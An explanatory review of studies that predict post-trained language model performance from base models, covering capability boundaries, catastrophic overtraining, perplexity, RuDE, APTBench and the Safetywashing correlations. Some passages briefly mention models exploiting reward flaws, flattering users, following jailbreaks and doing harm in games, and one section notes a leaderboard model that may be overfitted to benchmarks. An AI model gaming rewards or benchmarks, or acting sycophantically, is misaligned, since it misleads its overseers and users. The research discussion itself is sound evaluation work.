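A developer with several base models would normally post-train the one with the best benchmark scores. This works if post-training roughly preserves the models' ranking, but the ranking may change because post-training improves some skills far more than others, and recipes differ. In one model family, longer pretraining raised the base model's scores but lowered those of the assistants post-trained from it.

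### The best scores for a given amount of compute

Zhang and colleagues use pretraining compute instead of base scores to predict what they call the capability boundary, the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed.

Most regressions estimate an average. Suppose developers have made 100 assistants from base models trained with the same compute, and 60 of them score 30%, 37 score 50% and 3 score 60%. An ordinary regression would estimate the average, about 38%. Zhang and colleagues instead use quantile regression, which gives a penalty of 0.98 for every point by which a model lies above the curve and only 0.02 for every point by which it lies below. Raising the curve from 50% to 60% reduces the penalty for the three best assistants by 3 × 10 × 0.98 = 29.4 and increases it for the rest by 97 × 10 × 0.02 = 19.4, so the curve ends up at 60%.

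Over the whole range of compute, Zhang and colleagues fit the boundary with the usual S-shaped curve.

Fitting the curve to the single best model at each compute level would favor levels with more models, because the best of 200 will usually beat the best of 10 even if the recipes are equally good. One odd model can also distort such a curve. A fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scores 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next-best copies score 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate this model, but they note that such isolated spikes can come from overfitting to a benchmark or from leaked test questions.

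Most of the data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which closed in March 2025. Zhang and colleagues added Proteus-2k, a set of more than 2,000 models missing from the leaderboard. These models date from April 2024 to March 2026, and some are built on newer families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The table shows the boundary at 10^24 FLOPs, roughly the compute needed to train a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens.

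| Benchmark | Boundary at 10^24 FLOPs | Gain from post-training | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.8% | Large | Rose at first, then settled |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70.0% | Small | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | Small | Stable |
| MATH, hardest problems | 53.9% | Large | Kept rising |
| MuSR | 53.5% | Small | Stable |
| GPQA | 42.4% | Small | Stable |

### Does the boundary hold for newer models?

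A developer planning a new model needs a boundary that will still hold when the model is finished. For the test across periods described earlier, Zhang and colleagues sorted the leaderboard models into four periods. The share of newer models below the boundary differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignores compute.

These error figures are a weak test by themselves. A useless boundary set at 100% for every benchmark would beat the S-shaped curve, because all models would fall below it and its error would be exactly 2 points. The penalty from the regression is a better measure because it also grows when the boundary is too high. On newer models, the S-shaped curve had a penalty about 21% lower than the flat line, but only about 1% lower than a step function with one constant for each range of compute. So compute clearly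 helps to predict the best scores, but the S-shape predicts them barely better than simple steps. The test also left out newer models whose compute was outside the range used in the fit, so it doesn't show how well the curve extrapolates.

Some of the Proteus-2k models appeared a year after the leaderboard closed, so they can be used to check the boundary over a longer period. On most benchmarks, the old boundary was still above the best new scores. The main exceptions were the hardest MATH problems, where the boundary rose mostly for models with a lot of compute.

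A separate formula based on model size and release date shows roughly how fast maths improved. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. The 53.9% in the table comes from a curve fitted to all periods together, so it is probably much too low for a developer with a current maths recipe.

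Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowledge still depends on scale and post-training doesn't remove the advantage of larger base models. Maths depends less on scale. In public data on leading commercial models, scores on the hardest MATH problems did not rise with pretraining compute, while GPQA scores clearly did.

### Base scores compared with the boundary

Base models score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on IFEval and MATH. A base model's MMLU-Pro score is therefore a fair estimate of what post-training can reach. But a low IFEval score doesn't rule out a good assistant, because the base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions yet. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing whole responses.

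Results from Maia Polo and colleagues also suggested that post-training changes knowledge less than instruction following. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know statistics about the US population, such as how many 16-year-olds have ever used marijuana. Instruction tuning improved some models and worsened others, but made little difference overall.

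Zhang and colleagues also found that the best post-trained scores rose fairly steadily with compute, while base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less. They conclude that compute predicts a model's potential more reliably than its raw base score does. If so, a large base model with a disappointing score may still be worth post-training.

The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favors the boundary. Each base score comes from a single model, while the boundary draws on many post-trained models and so should be smoother. The formula also prevents the fitted curve from falling as compute grows. The boundary describes all the models at a compute level together, so it can't show that a particular base model with a low score will overtake one with a high score.

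Zhang and colleagues also fitted boundaries to the principal components of the six benchmark scores. Only the PC-1 boundary rose clearly with compute, while those for PC-2 and PC-3 were almost flat. Compute can therefore help predict a model's general level, but not whether it will be unusually good at one kind of task, like model E in the invented table.

### The boundary and a typical recipe

The boundary doesn't measure how well most recipes do. In the example with 100 assistants, the boundary is 60%, and it would still be 60% if the other 97 assistants all scored 10%, even though a developer with an ordinary recipe would probably get a much lower score.

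Zhang and colleagues describe the boundary as a level that a reasonably competitive recipe can reliably reach. But only 2% of the models in the pool exceed it, so a recipe picked from the pool at random would almost certainly fall short. A well-funded laboratory may do better than most entries on a public leaderboard, but we can't tell from the boundary how much better. A developer who wants to know the typical result could fit the median with the same method, and the distance between the two curves would show how much the recipe matters.

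Each benchmark also has its own boundary, and a different model may reach each one. A recipe that focuses on maths might reach the boundary on MATH but fall well short of it on IFEval, so the six numbers in the table are not a forecast of any single model's scores.

The number of attempts matters too. The four periods include 633 models built on Llama 3 8B but only a few dozen built on Llama 3.1 70B. Developers may not have found the best recipes for the larger model yet, so the boundary at high compute may be too low. The 98th percentile doesn't grow with the number of entries as a maximum does, but an estimate from so few models is imprecise.

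### When instruction tuning lowers the score

On some tests, the base model scores higher than its instruction-tuned version. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared base and tuned versions of models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the two versions did about equally well on GSM8K. Llama 3 70B scored 95.4% as a base model and 91.5% after tuning. Without the examples, its base version still scored 90.8%, but its tuned version fell to about 58%. The gap for Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion parameters, was almost as large.

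They found a similar but smaller effect on MedCalc, a set of more than 1,000 medical calculations, again without examples in the prompt. The base version scored higher than the tuned version for six of the eight models. The gap was 7 points for Llama 3 70B and 6 points for Kimi K2, while DeepSeek V3.1 improved by 3 points with tuning. The largest gaps were 33 points for Llama 3 3B and 23 points for SmolLM 3B. However, the paper lists identical base scores for these two models in six of the seven question categories, which is very unlikely for two different models and may be a mistake.

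Munjal and colleagues' scoring method may have favored the base models. They gave each model 20 attempts at a question and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. A base model with a 10% chance of solving each question on any attempt would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. A tuned model that gives the same answer every time and is right on 70% of the questions would score only 70%, although it is seven times as likely to be right on a single attempt.

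The base and tuned models also generated their attempts differently. The base models started each answer with a different likely first token, which forces some variety, and then continued with the most likely text. The tuned models produced ordinary random samples. Munjal and colleagues leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

Sampling can't explain the whole drop, because the tuned version of Llama 3 70B gained more than 30 points when given worked examples. A model trained to answer questions shouldn't need examples to solve school maths, so the wording of the prompt or how the grader found the final answer may account for some of the drop. Munjal and colleagues warn that different prompt templates could change some of their results.

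On Math-500, a selection of 500 competition problems, the gap between base and tuned models depended heavily on the grader. The base version of Qwen3 14B led the tuned version by 10.8 points under one grader, but by 0.8 points under another that checks more carefully whether two mathematical expressions are equal. For Kimi K2, changing the grader changed which version scored higher. Small models still gained a lot from tuning. Llama 3 3B, for example, went from 29% to 67%.

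These results are only weak evidence that instruction tuning destroys mathematical ability, but they show how easily an evaluator can get the sign of post-training's effect wrong. To fit a curve from base scores to post-trained scores, we would have to use the same number of attempts and the same grader for all the models, and find a prompt that suits both versions of each model.

### When longer pretraining makes a worse assistant

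Base scores can also be misleading when a developer compares earlier and later versions of the same model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. They took six of the many checkpoints the institute had published, ranging from 0.04 trillion to 3.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, and fine-tuned each on the same instruction data.

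They used Anthropic-HH, a dataset with a preferred and a rejected response to each of 180,000 instructions, and trained the models to imitate the preferred ones. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates and kept the one that gave the best instruction following on AlpacaEval, where another language model compares the trained model's responses with those of a reference model.

The base model improved throughout pretraining, but the assistants tuned from its checkpoints did not. The assistant made from the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% lower on AlpacaEval and 2% lower on ARC than the one made from the checkpoint at 2.3 trillion. It performed about as well as an assistant made after 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They also saw it with a second instruction dataset, Tulu, once pretraining went beyond about 2.5 trillion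 tokens.

When OLMo-1B was trained to answer questions about images, more pretraining kept improving its scores on image tasks but also made it forget more of its other skills. On PIQA, a test of everyday physics, it forgot enough that more pretraining gave a worse final model.

They ran the same experiments on two larger models, OLMo 2 7B and LLM360 Amber 7B, and report no overtraining in the OLMo model up to 3 trillion tokens. This could be because the model is larger and had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,500 for OLMo-1B when its assistants began to get worse. If that ratio is what matters, which they didn't test, OLMo 2 7B would reach the same point at about 17 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion, which is not far from that.

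### Why a longer-trained model might be more fragile

Post-training changes a model's parameters, and some of these changes damage what the model learned in pretraining. Springer and colleagues explain the effect by arguing that parameters become more sensitive as pretraining continues, so a change of the same size does more damage. At first, extra pretraining improves the model by more than the added damage worsens it. Later, the damage grows faster than the improvement, and the post-trained model gets worse.

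The OLMo-1B checkpoints can't establish this explanation because they come from a single training run, in which later checkpoints had also trained at lower learning rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained separate small models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in each run.

They then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise raised the loss on web text more in models with more pretraining. As pretraining grew longer, the loss of the noised models first fell and then rose, and it began to rise earlier with larger noise. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

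They also proved a version of this result for a two-layer linear network, which is much simpler than a language model. Such a network learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If d is the width of the network, γ² the variance of the noise and σ the strength of the next feature, learning that feature changes the expected loss after noise by about

(2dγ² − σ) × σ

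Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but noise damages the learned feature, which adds 2dγ²σ. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.2. Learning features with strengths of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1 then changes the loss by −0.8, −0.15 and +0.01. Extra training therefore lowers the noisy network's loss until the next feature is weaker than 0.2, after which it raises the loss.

A lower learning rate reduces the damage because it changes the parameters less, but the model may learn less from the instruction data. Whether overtraining appears therefore depends on how the best learning rate changes with more pretraining. If that rate falls quickly, the assistant can keep improving. When Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate of their small models separately for each task, models with longer pretraining still forgot more web text after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks shown. On two of the six,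 longer pretraining also made the fine-tuned models worse at the task itself.

### Later evidence on overtraining

Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) found in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* that the drop also depends on how the developer moves from pretraining to fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints on the same two instruction datasets and compared the usual abrupt switch to instruction data with two gentler methods. One shifts gradually from the pretraining objective to the instruction objective, and the other mixes a fixed share of pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. Both kept good instruction following and lost less from long pretraining than the abrupt switch did. This supports the original finding but also suggests that a developer can avoid part of the drop by changing the fine-tuning method. Another follow-up, *(How) Learning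 Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), studies the influence of the learning rate.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) provides indirect support from other language models. To test stability, it makes a small change during fine-tuning and checks whether the model still ends up at a similar solution. Longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable in small vision models, but not consistently in language models, including a version of BERT, where it sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. However, the BERT model had gone through its pretraining data about 100 times, unlike current language models. Instability also doesn't necessarily make a model worse, so the study is stronger evidence for growing sensitivity than for the drop in scores.

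More pretraining does not always hurt post-training. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Springer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Isik and colleagues in which fine-tuning for translation did not get worse with longer pretraining. Springer and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning to future work, so it is unclear whether a full modern post-training recipe would reduce the effect they found or add to it.

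The best evidence for overtraining comes from one small model trained on a very high number of tokens per parameter, where it lowered performance by 2% to 3%. Differences between model families are often much larger, so overtraining would rarely change which family a developer should choose. It matters more when deciding when to stop pretraining a small model. Bhagia and colleagues could not have seen the problem in their model ladder, because its models stopped at 200 tokens per parameter and none of them went through post-training. A developer can check for overtraining by fine-tuning a few late checkpoints with the intended recipe, which takes little compute for a small model.

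## Which tests of a base model best predict its post-trained performance?

To choose a base model to post-train, developers usually look at benchmark scores and perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Lower perplexity is better. A model with a perplexity of 3 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

### Perplexity at a fixed size

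Larger models have lower perplexity and usually do better after fine-tuning. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether perplexity still helps predict fine-tuned performance when all the models are the same size. They trained 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model, each on 100 billion tokens. Thirty-five of them combine seven training objectives with five learning rates. The objectives include the usual next-token prediction, span corruption (filling in short stretches of hidden text), and several mixtures. The other 15 variants differ mainly in their data. For example, some were trained only on web pages and some only on the longest quarter of the documents.

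They then fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task: common-sense questions, questions that come with a retrieved document, and questions the model has to answer from memory. This training is narrower than an assistant's, which has to prepare the model for a wide range of requests.

Zeng and colleagues compared 50 models in all 1,225 possible pairs, checking whether the model with the lower perplexity did better after fine-tuning. It did worse in 67% of the pairs on common sense, and in 62% and 65% on the other two tasks, so picking the model with the lower perplexity was less accurate than picking at random.

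The published data suggest why perplexity can be a poor predictor when models have different pretraining objectives. The next-token model with the lowest learning rate has a perplexity of about 2.5 and scores about 70% on common sense after fine-tuning. The span-corruption model with the highest learning rate has a perplexity of about 3.3 and scores about 75%. Perplexity measures next-token prediction, which span corruption does not train a model to do, so the second model has a worse perplexity even though it is the better starting point for this task.

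How well perplexity predicts post-trained performance also depends on the text used to measure it. Zeng and colleagues used the Pile, which contains code, scientific papers and books as well as web pages. Of two variants with the same objective and learning rate, the one trained only on web pages has a higher perplexity than the one trained on a broad mixture (2.7 against 2.5), but it scores higher on common sense. The difference in scores is less than a point and could be noise. Even so, the comparison shows that a model can lower its perplexity on the Pile by learning to predict code, which doesn't help it with everyday questions.

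### Why a measure can work across sizes and fail within one

A high correlation across models of different sizes may not help a developer choose between two base models of the same size, as these six invented models show.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 12.0 | 30% |
| B | 1 billion | 11.0 | 27% |
| C | 8 billion | 8.0 | 55% |
| D | 8 billion | 7.5 | 52% |
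| E | 70 billion | 5.0 | 80% |
| F | 70 billion | 4.8 | 78% |

The correlation between perplexity and the final score is −0.98, but perplexity ranks models of the same size in the wrong order. The model with lower perplexity does better in all 12 pairs of models with different sizes, but worse in all three pairs of the same size.

Model size has a large, consistent effect on both perplexity and fine-tuned performance, so it accounts for nearly all of the correlation between them. Among models of the same size, differences come from the data, the objective and the learning rate, and changing any of these can lower perplexity without improving the fine-tuned model. For example, in the OLMo-1B checkpoints that Springer and colleagues studied, longer pretraining raised the base models' scores but eventually lowered the scores of the assistants fine-tuned from them.

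### Better measures for models of the same size

Zeng and colleagues tried four other measures. One was perplexity on hidden spans of text instead of next tokens. The other three were few-shot scores, one on each of the three kinds of task they later used for fine-tuning. The table shows how often each measure picked the better model of a pair.

| Measure on the base model | Common sense | With a document | From memory |
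|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Hidden-span perplexity | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot common sense | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Few-shot with a document | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Few-shot from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |

The few-shot test with a document was the best single predictor overall. Its prompt contains five worked examples, each with a retrieved document, so it measures how well a base model uses information it is given. The few-shot score with a document was also the best predictor of the fine-tuned score with a document, but the few-shot score from memory predicted the fine-tuned score from memory slightly worse than chance.

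Hidden-span perplexity may predict performance well partly because it reflects which objective a model was trained with. In the published data, it is about 11 for models trained on next tokens and about 6 for models trained on one of the mixed objectives. The models with the mixed objective also do better after fine-tuning on common sense. Most developers train all their candidates on next tokens, so this signal would be much weaker for them.

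Zeng and colleagues also trained a set of decision trees to predict the winner of a pair from all five measures. They trained this classifier on pairs from 30 of the models, tested it on pairs from the other 20, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The classifier picked the wrong winner in 25% to 27% of the pairs, compared with 63% to 69% for perplexity. They base their claim to have cut the relative error by more than half on this comparison.

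However, perplexity is an easy baseline to beat because it is worse than guessing. If we reversed its predictions, it would be wrong on 31% to 37% of the pairs, and the classifier would reduce that error rate by only a fifth to a quarter. We would have to fine-tune some of the variants to know to reverse the predictions, but the classifier also needs fine-tuned models to learn from. A classifier trained on one task still chose correctly 71% to 73% of the time on the others, so a developer could reuse it for a new task.

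The classifier was right about 90% of the time on the fifth of model pairs with the largest gaps in fine-tuned score, but did little better than chance on the fifth with the smallest gaps. Choosing the wrong model from a nearly equal pair loses little performance, so the error rate understates the method's usefulness. When used to draw up a shortlist, the classifier always ranked the best model in its top seven or eight. If it was choosing from the 20 held-out models, as the setup suggests, a developer would still have to fine-tune more than a third of them to find the best one.

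### RuDE: can the base model recognize a good answer?

Li and colleagues found that base models' accuracy on MMLU and similar knowledge tests correlated only weakly with their instruction-tuned versions' scores on HealthBench, which grades free-form answers to medical questions. A model may have learned the relevant facts and still write an answer that leaves out a warning or doesn't address part of the question.

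Base models usually can't write good answers to such questions, so Li and colleagues test whether the models can recognize a good answer. They call the method RuDE, for rubric-based discriminative evaluation. A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each. In one example, an emergency doctor asks about new guidelines for cardiac arrest. An answer earns 10 points for giving the correct depth of chest compressions and loses 6 for recommending the drug vasopressin in place of epinephrine.

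They build the pairs in three steps:

1. A strong model (Gemini 3 Pro) writes an answer. Another model (GPT-4.1) checks it against every criterion and sends it back with comments until it meets all of them.
2. The first model writes a flawed answer of about the same length that violates only selected criteria. The checker confirms that it violates those and still meets the rest.
3. The two answers go into one question as options A and B, in random order.

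Li and colleagues made 28,683 pairs of answers from four existing benchmarks. A base model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the better answer a higher probability. The last column shows the average score of 16 base models on the easiest pairs, where the flawed answer violates five criteria (three in creative writing).

| Domain | Source | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
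| Complex instructions | AdvancedIF | 4,838 | 74.8% |
| Medicine | HealthBench | 3,673 | 65.2% |
| Creative writing | WritingBench | 7,739 | 59.7% |
| Law and finance | PRBench | 12,433 | 52.2% |

The flawed answers must be neither too easy nor too hard to spot. When Li and colleagues paired the best and worst of 32 ordinary answers to the same question, even GPT-5 picked the better of its own answers only 27% of the time. When they had a model rewrite only the relevant passage of a good answer, base models scored about 80%, probably because the models could detect the awkward edit. Li and colleagues manually checked 100 of the final pairs and agreed with 92% of the labels.

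The 16 base models range from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Eight are Qwen models, three are Gemma 3 models, two are versions of GLM-4.5, and the others are Seed-OSS 36B, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Li and colleagues correlated the base models' RuDE scores with the scores of their instruction-tuned versions on the original benchmarks. They report correlations generally above 0.90, including 0.91 on AdvancedIF.

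### How much does RuDE add?

These correlations are high, but they have the same weakness as the invented table. RuDE scores rise with model size. The three Gemma models average 45%, 58% and 62% from smallest to largest, and across all 16 models the average RuDE score correlates at about 0.85 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Larger models also tend to do better after instruction tuning, so parameter count alone might predict much of the final score.

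The design of the test may have strengthened this link. Li and colleagues rejected the method of rewriting one passage because a 30B and a 235B Qwen model scored almost the same on it (79.2% and 80.6%), which they took as a sign that it couldn't measure potential. But scores on a test chosen because it separates large models from small ones will correlate with anything else that grows with size.

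With only 16 models, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.91 runs from about 0.75 to 0.97. That interval assumes the models are independent, but half of them come from one developer.

Perplexity predicted the final score as well as RuDE did on AdvancedIF, with a correlation of 0.93, but its correlation was only 0.04 on HealthBench and 0.09 on the legal part of PRBench. RuDE's advantage is that it works across domains, which matters to a developer who doesn't know in advance where perplexity will fail.

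Qwen2.5 7B picked the better answer in only 41% of the easiest pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. The prompts are long, and small base models may sometimes fail to give a usable answer. If so, RuDE partly measures whether a model can handle a long question with two options. Swapping the order of the two options changed accuracy on AdvancedIF by about 3 points or less for every model except Qwen3 14B, whose accuracy changed by 8.6 points.

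Recipes are a harder problem, because each developer post-trained its own models. DeepSeek-V3.1 might score high before and after post-training because its developer is good at both pretraining and post-training, and its base model might respond less well to another developer's recipe. The comparison also includes only one instruction-tuned version of each base model, with one score per benchmark, so we can't estimate how much the final score would vary with the recipe.

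In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained three Qwen base models on HealthBench for 200 steps with the same reinforcement learning method. Qwen2.5 14B performed best, followed by Qwen3 4B and then Qwen2.5 7B. Their RuDE scores on HealthBench gave the same order (64%, 54% and 41%). Ranking the models by parameter count would have wrongly put the 7B model ahead of the 4B model.

The experiment compared only three models, so a random ranking would match the result one time in six. Qwen3 is also a newer generation than Qwen2.5, so ranking by release date would also have put the 4B model above the 7B one. The reward came from rubrics like those behind the RuDE pairs, which favors the method. The experiment supports RuDE for this kind of training but is weak evidence about recipes with different data and goals.

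Li and colleagues acknowledge that recognizing a good answer may be necessary for writing one but isn't sufficient. They also note that RuDE can't predict problems that arise during post-training, such as a model learning to exploit flaws in the reward.

### What RuDE measures about safety

Li and colleagues sort the rubric criteria into four groups: competence (such as facts and logic), content (such as completeness), control (such as format and length) and compliance (safety, persona and usefulness). The safety criteria include refusing harmful requests, staying within ethical limits and adding suitable warnings.

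The base models chose the better answer slightly more often on compliance, where they averaged 52.0%, than on the other three groups, where they averaged 49.3% to 49.9%. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest at 63.0% and Qwen2.5 7B lowest at 39.6%. Li and colleagues describe high compliance scores as a sign that a model is safe and helpful.

The evidence doesn't show that base-model scores predict how safely a model behaves after post-training. The correlations are between a base model's score on a whole domain and its instruction-tuned version's score on the corresponding benchmark. None is between the safety criteria and how often the post-trained model refuses harmful requests or behaves safely in other ways. The overall compliance score can also rise because a model is better at recognizing a consistent persona. And a base model could reliably recognize the safer of two answers without any tendency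 to produce it, or score poorly and still learn that tendency in post-training. To test the link, researchers would have to score the safety criteria separately and compare those scores with the post-trained models' results on a safety benchmark.

### APTBench: turning agent work into questions

Ruan and colleagues forecast agent performance from the scores of post-trained models. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) try to forecast it from the base model in *APTBench*. Base models can't yet carry out long agent tasks, so *APTBench* turns records of successful attempts by people or agents into questions that a base model can answer after seeing a few examples.

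Suppose an agent fixed a bug in ten steps. Qin and colleagues show the base model the first six and ask it to choose the plan for step seven from several options, the wrong ones being plans from later steps. In another type of question, the model writes the next command and gets credit only for an exact match. A third type tests a specific skill, such as finding the faulty lines in a file or choosing a working patch over ones that failed.

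APTBench has 3,727 questions on software engineering, which cover setting up code and fixing bugs, and 2,255 on deep research, in which an agent searches the web and writes an answer or a report. Qin and colleagues tested 14 base models. These are the average scores of six of them:

| Base model | Software engineering | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7 | 25.1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 24.3 | 27.2 |
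| Qwen3 4B | 38.8 | 40.5 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 49.9 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.0 | 66.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 52.6 | 53.1 |

The three smallest models are close in size, but Qwen3 4B scores far higher on APTBench than the other two, so the scores don't depend on size alone. Qin and colleagues attribute such gaps to pretraining data that includes agent work. This is plausible, but the three developers differ in many other ways.

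### Does APTBench predict agent performance?

To compare APTBench with general benchmarks, Qin and colleagues collected the instruction-tuned models' SWE-bench Verified scores from public reports. General benchmarks predicted these scores poorly. Six models whose base versions scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU differed by about 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K as a base model, but its post-trained version did about as well on SWE-bench Verified as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1, whose base models both scored above 92. Across four agent benchmarks, most correlations with general benchmarks were negative.

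Qin and colleagues report a much stronger positive correlation for both parts of APTBench than for general benchmarks. They don't give the numbers in their text, so the comparison is best treated as qualitative. It also isn't quite fair to the general benchmarks, because the two sets of models differ. Qwen3 235B, Qwen3 32B, LongCat-Flash and Seed 1.6 are included only for the general benchmarks, because their base models are not public. With so few models, adding or removing four can change a correlation a lot.

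The models' similar MMLU scores also contribute to the low correlation. If all the candidates score between 86 and 88, one-point differences may be mostly noise, and no clear relationship can appear. In a pool that also included much weaker models, MMLU would probably correlate with SWE-bench Verified, for the reason the invented table illustrates. The low correlation shows that MMLU is a poor guide to choosing among strong models, which is the choice developers usually face.

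Some of the questions add little information. The questions about locating a bug have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the 14 models scored between 22% and 34%. Models can fail other questions for trivial reasons. On writing the next command in bug fixing, GLM-4.5 scored 0, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27. A formatting problem is a more likely cause than complete inability. This result puts GLM-4.5 below GLM-4.5-Air on the software average, 40.3 to 41.9. Without that test, GLM-4.5 would lead 46.0 to 44.0.

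In a second analysis, Qin and colleagues removed that question type and the other long-context types, which strengthened the correlation with SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that some base models handle long inputs poorly. However, they removed these questions after seeing the results, so the improvement needs checking on new models.

The evidence for deep research is weaker. Qin and colleagues found no widely accepted benchmark for it, so they also compared this part with SWE-bench Verified. The strong correlation may mean that both parts measure general agent skill, or how much effort a developer puts into agents, so it doesn't show that the score predicts how well a model does research.

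The software part of APTBench is more closely linked to its target, SWE-bench Verified. Several of its question types use problems from SWE-bench Lite, and both Lite and Verified are subsets of SWE-bench. A base model pretrained on the solutions could do better on both APTBench and SWE-bench Verified, and the correlation would then overstate how well APTBench predicts performance on new software tasks.

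### Choosing between the tests

The three studies differ most in what they hold fixed:

| Study | Base models | Same size? | Same post-training recipe? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 50 | Yes | Yes, for each task | Accuracy on three kinds of question |
| Li and colleagues, main test | 16 | No | No | Graded free-form answers |
| Li and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 3 | No | Yes | HealthBench score |
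| Qin and colleagues | Up to 14 | No | No | SWE-bench Verified score |

Zeng and colleagues' study has the best design for a developer choosing between models of one size, but the outcomes they measured are the least relevant to a modern assistant. The other two studies measured more relevant outcomes with a weaker design. We can't rank the hidden-span, few-shot, RuDE and APTBench tests because nobody has run all four on the same base models and compared the scores with the same post-trained results.

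For now, the choice of test should depend on the post-trained behavior being predicted. RuDE is a reasonable test for instruction following and long-form answers, and APTBench is a reasonable one for software agents. Either one has to predict better than parameter count, which serves as the baseline. Next-token perplexity is the least reliable test when the candidate models differ in training objective or data.

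A developer with several earlier base models can check these choices with fairly little compute. It already knows how those models performed after post-training with its own recipe, so it only has to run each test on the stored base models and count how often the test correctly predicts which of two similarly sized models performs better. If the recipe has changed since, it can briefly post-train the old base models again, as Li and colleagues did in their 200-step experiment.

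## Do capability scores also predict safety scores?

RuDE and APTBench aim to predict how capable a model will be after post-training. A safety team also wants to know how often the model will flatter its users or help with a dangerous request. If capability scores predicted these rates, researchers could reuse their existing curves with a safety benchmark as the target.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measures how closely capability and safety scores are related. The paper uses its title to mean presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is easy when a safety benchmark mostly measures capability.

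### Correlations with PC-1

Ren and colleagues scored 27 base models and 26 chat (instruction-tuned) models on 12 capability benchmarks. They calculated the first principal component (PC-1) of the scores separately for each set. It explained 78% of the variance in scores among the base models and 71% among the chat models.

They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores (their positions on PC-1) and their scores on each safety benchmark. Rank correlation compares the order of the models on the two measures and ignores the size of the gaps. They reversed some benchmarks so that a higher score always means a safer model. For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks correlate at 0.68 on average among the chat models, and the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. They treated correlations below 0.40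 as low.

| Benchmark | What a safer model does | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes which everyday actions are wrong | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA | Picks the truth over a common misconception | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a judge model rates highly | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Is right as often as its confidence implies | 0.20 | 0.03 |
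| Human-written jailbreaks | Doesn't carry out the harmful request | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Doesn't fall back on stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does less harm in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| WMDP | Knows less about making weapons | −0.89 | −0.91 |

The calibration row uses the correlation with MMLU accuracy instead of with the capability score. Training compute gave similar results to capability for most benchmarks. Among the 21 chat models with a compute estimate, compute correlated at 0.82 with ETHICS and −0.67 with sycophancy.

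The first three benchmarks correlate with capability about as strongly as capability benchmarks correlate with one another. A forecaster could predict them from PC-1 but would learn little about safety. A negative correlation is as useful for forecasting as a positive one of the same size. The correlation between capability and sycophancy scores is −0.67, which squares to 0.45, so the capability score accounts for a little under half of the variation in how the chat models rank on sycophancy.

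WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and Ren and colleagues count a right answer as unsafe. More capable models know more about these subjects, as they do about most others, so their safety scores on WMDP have a strong negative correlation with capability. The correlation doesn't show how willing the models are to share what they know.

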